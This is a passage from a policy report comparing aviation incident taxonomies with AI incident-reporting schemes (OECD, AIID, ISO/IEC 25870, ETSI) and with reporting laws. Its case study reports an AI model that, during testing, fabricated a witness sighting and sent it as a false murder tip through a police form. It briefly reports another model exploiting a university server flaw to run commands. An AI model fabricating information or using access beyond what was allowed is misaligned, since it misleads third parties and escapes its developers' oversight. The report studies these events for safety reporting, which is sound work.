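The OECD asked the joint AI committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC to turn its framework into an international standard, ISO/IEC 25870. *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, a set of slides by the project's editor, Garris, describes a working draft with 36 data elements and a target date of October 2027. The draft must pass through three more stages before publication. A guiding principle is to stay compatible with the OECD's fields.

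Compatibility does not extend to the definition of an incident. The draft defines one as an "event associated with an AI system that results or can result in harm", and a note includes near misses. The project seems to have changed on this point. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/IEC AWI 25870*, a national register entry, still gives the original scope from July 2025, which covered only incidents "that have occurred".

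If a self-driving car narrowly missed a pedestrian, the AIID and a database that followed the ISO/IEC draft would record an incident, but a database using the OECD's terms would record a serious hazard. A total of "AI incidents" across the three would therefore include such near misses from only two of them, an inconsistency that ICAO's common definitions exist to prevent.

Garris also lists the reporting frameworks that the project had analysed, which come from cybersecurity, medicine, consumer products and AI law. None comes from aviation. ISO/IEC 25870 will not specify who must report, when, or to whom. Annex 13 and Regulation 376/2014 specify these for aviation, so the standard would correspond only to the aviation taxonomy and not to the reporting duties that supply it with data.

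ETSI, a European standards organisation for telecommunications and computing, moved faster and published two specifications in March 2026, neither of which mentions aviation. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) sets up a directory that anyone can copy and host. Its entries give a name, an address and a contact for databases, specifications and other directories, but contain no incidents. ETSI modelled this on Global CVE, a decentralised counterpart of the CVE catalogue. Unlike the European Central Repository, it has no central collection of reports.

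ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) defines the record for a single incident. The record contains the OECD's 29 fields, seven of which are required, plus a required field for the format version. ETSI plans a third part for security incidents because it found that people working on AI safety and people working on AI security need different information.

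ETSI's first edition contains small copying errors. Its list of severity values leaves out "disaster" and includes "incident" twice, although Part 1 defines an AI disaster. The list of AI tasks omits "content generation", so a reporter whose incident involves a chatbot's fabricated text or a deepfake image has to look for another value or type one in. The machine-readable version of the format lacks several commas, and software will reject it until someone adds them. Though small, errors in the lists can make coding inconsistent.

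### Proposals for reporting systems

Other researchers have focused on how to collect reports. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a CSET brief, sets out what a mandatory report should include. It builds on CSET's earlier proposal for a federated system that combines mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. ETSI cites the brief.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons for the United States from nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries. Its framework has seven dimensions, including who submits and receives reports, whether the law requires them, whether reporters stay anonymous and what happens after a report is submitted. These choices determine which events reach the people who classify them. The difference between French and German aviation reporting suggests that such choices can affect the number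 of recorded events more than any taxonomy.

### The schemes compared

The table compares ADREP with the three AI schemes that are in use or published. ISO/IEC 25870 is still a draft and may change.

| | ADREP | AIID | OECD framework | ETSI TS 104 158 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit recorded | Occurrence | Incident (with variants) or issue | AI incident or hazard | AI incident or hazard |
| Severity scale | Accident, serious incident, incident | None for the whole database | Hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster | As OECD, without disaster |
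| Event sequence | Coded events in order, with flight phase | Only in the linked reports | Only in the free-text description | Only in the free-text description |
| Causal fields | Descriptive and explanatory factors | GMF taxonomy, optional | Six links between system and incident, mandatory; other fields optional | As OECD |
| Custodian | ICAO, with EASA managing the larger ECCAIRS taxonomy | Responsible AI Collaborative; contributors maintain their own taxonomies | OECD | ETSI for the format; no central database |

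## Where the aviation model fits AI incidents and where it does not

An aviation-style record would capture parts of an AI incident that current AI schemes leave to free text, especially the order in which things went wrong. The rest of the aviation model is harder to transfer because AI has no equivalent of the airlines that must report, the investigators who establish the facts, or the flight counts that ICAO uses to calculate accident rates. A case from July 2026 illustrates both points.

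### One false tip, coded twice

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was taking an automated test in which, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, one of which was on a police site that collects tips. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the site gave no description of the perpetrator. The model left the name and contact fields empty. The tip was marked as spam, and no investigator received it.

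According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying anything or sending anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the police, who had known nothing about the tip, say Anthropic notified them on 7 October. Anthropic gives the date as 8 October. The next day, it described the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), without naming the police department.

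The OECD's seven mandatory fields could look like this. The entries are illustrative, not official.

| OECD field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Title | AI model sends false murder tip to police |
| Description | During a test on live websites, a model invented a sighting and submitted it through a police form |
| How the AI system relates to the incident | The AI system caused it; human error (incomplete instructions) |
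| Submitter | Anthropic |
| Supporting material | Anthropic's report, police statement, press coverage |
| Severity | Hazard |
| Type of harm | Psychological (potential, to the victim's family) |

Severity is the hardest field to fill in. Nobody followed up the tip, so the coder can argue that no harm occurred and choose "hazard". The police might prefer "incident", because they regard a fabricated witness statement as serious in itself. This record would lack the date and place, which are optional.

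ADREP has no values for AI, so the example record below uses ADREP's layers (class, categories, events and factors) with invented values.

| Layer | Illustrative entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Incident | Judgement about what could have followed |
| Categories | Improper form submission; fabricated information; test affecting a live system | No agreed list exists |
| Event 1, test run | Test sends the model to a live police page | Anthropic's account |
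| Event 2, test run | Model invents a sighting | Text of the tip |
| Event 3, test run | Model submits the form, 18 July, 11:27 p.m. | Police records |
| Event 4, after submission | Tip marked as spam | Police records |
| Event 5, review | Anthropic discovers the tip, 28 September | Press report |
| Descriptive factor | Tip form (subject), accepts anonymous entries (modifier) | Anthropic's account |
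| Explanatory factor | Test instructions (subject), test designer (person), incomplete (modifier) | Inference |
| Explanatory factor | Review of test transcripts (subject), Anthropic (organisation), too narrow (modifier) | Inference |

The second record separates two problems that the first combines. The instructions let the model submit the form, and nobody at Anthropic noticed for ten weeks. Better instructions would fix only the first problem. The second seems to have had its own cause. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had concentrated its reviews on cybersecurity tests and has since extended them to other tasks with internet access. The chain of events also includes the spam marking, which kept the tip from investigators. An analyst with a hundred such records could check how often only someone else's safeguard prevented harm.

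The coder has to guess in several places. Aviation coders choose a class by asking how likely an accident was, but here someone must first decide what would count as the accident. An anonymous tip with no description was very unlikely to lead to a wrongful arrest, but it could easily have wasted a detective's afternoon if it had got through. Nobody has explained why it was marked as spam, so the coder can't tell whether a reliable filter caught it or the police were lucky.

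ADREP's explanatory factors distinguish people from the equipment and procedures they use, and a language model that reads instructions and decides what to type fits neither group well. If the coder treats the model as a person, the coder must give a reason for its behaviour. Anthropic says the model was apparently only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, but adds that this view may change. If the coder treats the model as equipment, the coder can record a malfunction, but it is not obvious that there was one, because the model performed an example task on a webpage, as instructed.

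Even the number of occurrences is uncertain. Anthropic saw models submit forms improperly in two public tests and during internal use. An analyst could open a separate record for each case or treat the later cases as variants of the first, as the AI Incident Database might.

### One kind of machine, or hundreds

ADREP describes aircraft in flight and the people and places that support them. AI incidents have no such common setting. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) gives three examples: a recognition system that mistakes the text on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate, a companion chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager towards suicide, and deepfakes that get past a bank's identity checks. These events share almost no causes, so a single list of event types would be either too long to use or too vague to help.

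One answer is a modular taxonomy, with a short core for every incident and extra fields for particular kinds. Other industries already divide their reporting this way. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that the International Atomic Energy Agency runs separate systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation staff. American drug safety reporting instead uses one main system with different forms for different reporters.

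Dividing AI incidents by sector, the obvious choice, works badly for the Philadelphia case. Although the case involved a police site, no police force was using the model. A policing module would probably have fields for the accuracy of a facial recognition match or the officer who relied on it, and all of them would be empty. A module for AI agents (systems that take actions on their own, such as filling in forms) would suit the case much better, with fields for what the model had permission to do, whether it could reach live systems and who was monitoring it. The same fields would also suit an incident outside policing, such as an agent deleting a company's files.

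Modules based on what the AI system does look more promising than modules based on where the harm occurs, though some incidents will need both. ADREP already lets coders assign more than one category to an occurrence. Adding modules would make the taxonomy larger, however, and aviation coders make mistakes even with a few dozen categories.

Modules will not help much with incidents that have no clear beginning or end. A coder can put the events of an aviation accident in order within a single flight, but a chatbot that deepens someone's depression over six months may never produce one message that an investigator could call the event. For such cases, the event chain would have to be more like a medical history, listing the dates on which the person's condition or the chatbot's behaviour changed.

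### Counting without departures

Aviation can turn counts of accidents into rates. In its 2025 safety report, ICAO counted 95 accidents on scheduled commercial flights in 2024, up from 66 in 2023. Airlines also flew more in 2024, so the accident rate is a better comparison. It rose from 1.87 to 2.56 accidents per million departures.

AI has no agreed equivalent of the flights or flight hours used to calculate aviation accident rates. Suppose a database holds 100 chatbot incidents from one year and 200 from the next. The rate per conversation fell by a third if people had three times as many conversations in the second year, but rose by two thirds if they had only 20 per cent more. An agent might complete one task in a day but take ten thousand actions, so incident rates per task and per action could rank two systems in opposite orders.

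Often only the developer could calculate an incident rate. Anthropic says it has Claude complete each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times because the model may respond differently each time. Anthropic could therefore, in principle, work out how often runs with live internet access end in an improper form submission. Outsiders know of three settings in which this happened but can't tell whether it is common.

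Some kinds of AI have a natural unit of exposure, such as miles driven for self-driving cars or scans read for medical imaging systems. A modular taxonomy could include a measure of exposure in the modules for these systems and leave it out of the others until someone finds a sensible one. Aviation also uses more than one measure, including deaths per passenger mile.

The lack of a rate also hinders learning less than it hinders comparison. Investigators traced the Boeing 787 fire at Heathrow to a battery and recommended changes without needing to know how often parked aircraft burn. Similarly, an AI developer could read about the Philadelphia case and check its own test instructions. But without exposure data, nobody can say which of two AI systems is safer, or whether AI as a whole is becoming more dangerous.

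### Who supplies the facts

Aviation databases hold reports from airlines, crews, controllers and official investigators, while AI databases depend largely on the press. A journalist could not easily have found the Philadelphia tip, because even the police didn't know an AI model had written it. It became public because Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found.

Wei and Heim conclude that independent databases such as the AI Incident Database often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. Most of the database's leading contributors come from civil society, and companies have not contributed to it the way that, for example, dam engineers contribute to the American directory of dam incidents. Eight of the nine industries that Wei and Heim examined have reporting systems beyond independent databases.

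McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, hoped that companies and governments would build their own collections and share them. Eight years after work began, this has not happened in the way McGregor intended. Part of the reason is American liability law. A claimant suing for damages has to establish a harm, and an incident record describes a harm and its causes. The claimant's lawyers may be able to obtain that record through legal discovery. More candid and detailed records are more useful to engineers, but they also increase the company's legal risk.

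The risk became more concrete in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction. About two thousand similar lawsuits were awaiting the outcome. Companies do collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports. These serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as a harm.

McGregor recommends that companies record incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. This might well make products safer, but it would do little for anyone outside the company, because a requirement such as "block form submissions during tests" doesn't show what happened or how often. Aviation's databases are valuable because an authority in one country can read about an event in another.

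Aviation addresses the fear of reporting with legal protection. European law mainly protects the pilot or mechanic who reports a mistake, and it does not exempt the airline from compensating passengers after a crash. A similar AI law would protect the engineer who reports a faulty test but leave the company open to claims, so it would remove only part of the obstacle McGregor describes. Protecting companies from those claims would go further than European aviation law does, and people harmed by their products would have good reason to object.

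The design of reporting systems involves a similar tension. According to Wei and Heim, a system can aim at learning or at holding companies accountable, but it rarely does both, because the threat of fines deters voluntary reports. They suggest that a country with both aims may need separate systems, such as a voluntary one like the FAA's and another through which citizens' complaints can lead to audits.

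Using several reporting channels would also catch more events. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of all reports and added details to another 7 per cent that someone else had already filed. In the Philadelphia case, the police held the time-stamped tip and Anthropic held the instructions that led to it, and both records are needed to explain the event.

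### Security reports and safety reports

Computer security and AI safety specialists both talk about incidents, but they want different records. Security teams want the technical details of a flaw, kept confidential until it is fixed. People studying harm to the public need to know who was affected and how, and usually have no reason to wait. In work for the OECD, McGregor and Kathrin Grosse found that forcing either group's methods on the other slows the adoption of reporting.

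Anthropic's October report includes both kinds of event. In one case, a model could not reach a scientific tool on a university's website, found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there. A security team would immediately recognise this as a security incident. The other case, a false tip sent through a police form, involved no break-in, and the police saw no sign that anyone had breached their systems. Anthropic withheld the names of all the organisations, partly to avoid exposing their vulnerabilities. This precaution makes sense for the university but is much less useful for the police, because their form worked as designed.

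McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents and to label the data clearly as security data. Governments have decades of experience with such data, and collecting it meets less political resistance than gathering evidence of harm that claimants could use against powerful companies. The advice is realistic, but a government that followed it would record the incident involving the university's server and miss the false tip. The label would at least help analysts avoid mistaking a count of security incidents for a count of AI incidents.

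A shared core could hold the date, the system, the order of events and the outcome, and a restricted annex could hold the technical details of any flaw. Aviation already separates confidential reports from public lessons, but the two groups would still have to agree on what belongs in the core.

### Who could require reports, or keep them

ADREP works because a treaty body maintains the vocabulary and its member states have a duty to send data. No institution combines the two roles for AI. The main candidates differ in who would report and what they would cover:

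| Measure | Who reports | To whom | Which events |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for general-purpose models | Serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents |
| H.R. 9333, a bill in the US Congress | Voluntary to begin with | The federal government | A wide range, from vulnerabilities to catastrophes |
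| SAFE, a Linux Foundation proposal | Participating organisations | A shared exchange | Mainly security incidents |

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, which include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers of high-risk systems generally have 15 days to report one, and less if someone has died. The Act as passed in 2024 set August 2026 as the start of this duty, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. A separate reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models began in August 2025.

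SB 53, in force since January 2026, also gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The false tip would almost certainly fall outside both laws. European aviation rules are much broader and require pilots to report even events that could have become dangerous but did not.

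H.R. 9333, introduced in June 2026, is broader. McGregor reports that it is meant to define the whole range of terms, including hazards, failures, misuse and adverse events, and to create a path to federal reporting. He expects a difficult political fight over the definitions and thresholds. The White House has moved faster on security. According to an Axios report relayed by Slashdot, it told AI companies in October 2026 that reporting and correcting security incidents was "not optional". Such a demand can produce reports quickly, but it does not provide a taxonomy for comparing them.

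The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would rely on companies' willingness to share. CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, by Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, criticises the proposal by comparing it with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for American pilots. Accascina once used that system after he clipped the corner of restricted airspace because another radio call had made the controller's "remain clear" sound like "you are cleared". He was willing to report the error because NASA cannot punish pilots and has no commercial interest in the result. Filing promptly also gave him limited immunity.

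SAFE has no equivalent of NASA and gives no role to an international public institution. Governments and standards bodies could join only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina expects the founding companies' vocabulary and habits to become fixed during the pilot phase, after which other countries would find them hard to change. He wants public bodies such as the OECD to help shape the taxonomy from the start. He would also keep individual reports confidential but publish the lessons by default, so that a company could not suppress a lesson merely because it was embarrassing.

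A reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied that lawmakers would be reluctant to offer AI companies the immunity that makes NASA's system attractive. He also pointed out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft leave its course whether or not the pilot reports it, whereas an AI overseer that relies on voluntary reports sees only what companies disclose. Accascina agreed but said SAFE would at least provide a common system of record. Such a system could have recorded the Philadelphia case once Anthropic disclosed it, but the police would still have had to wait for Anthropic to find the tip.
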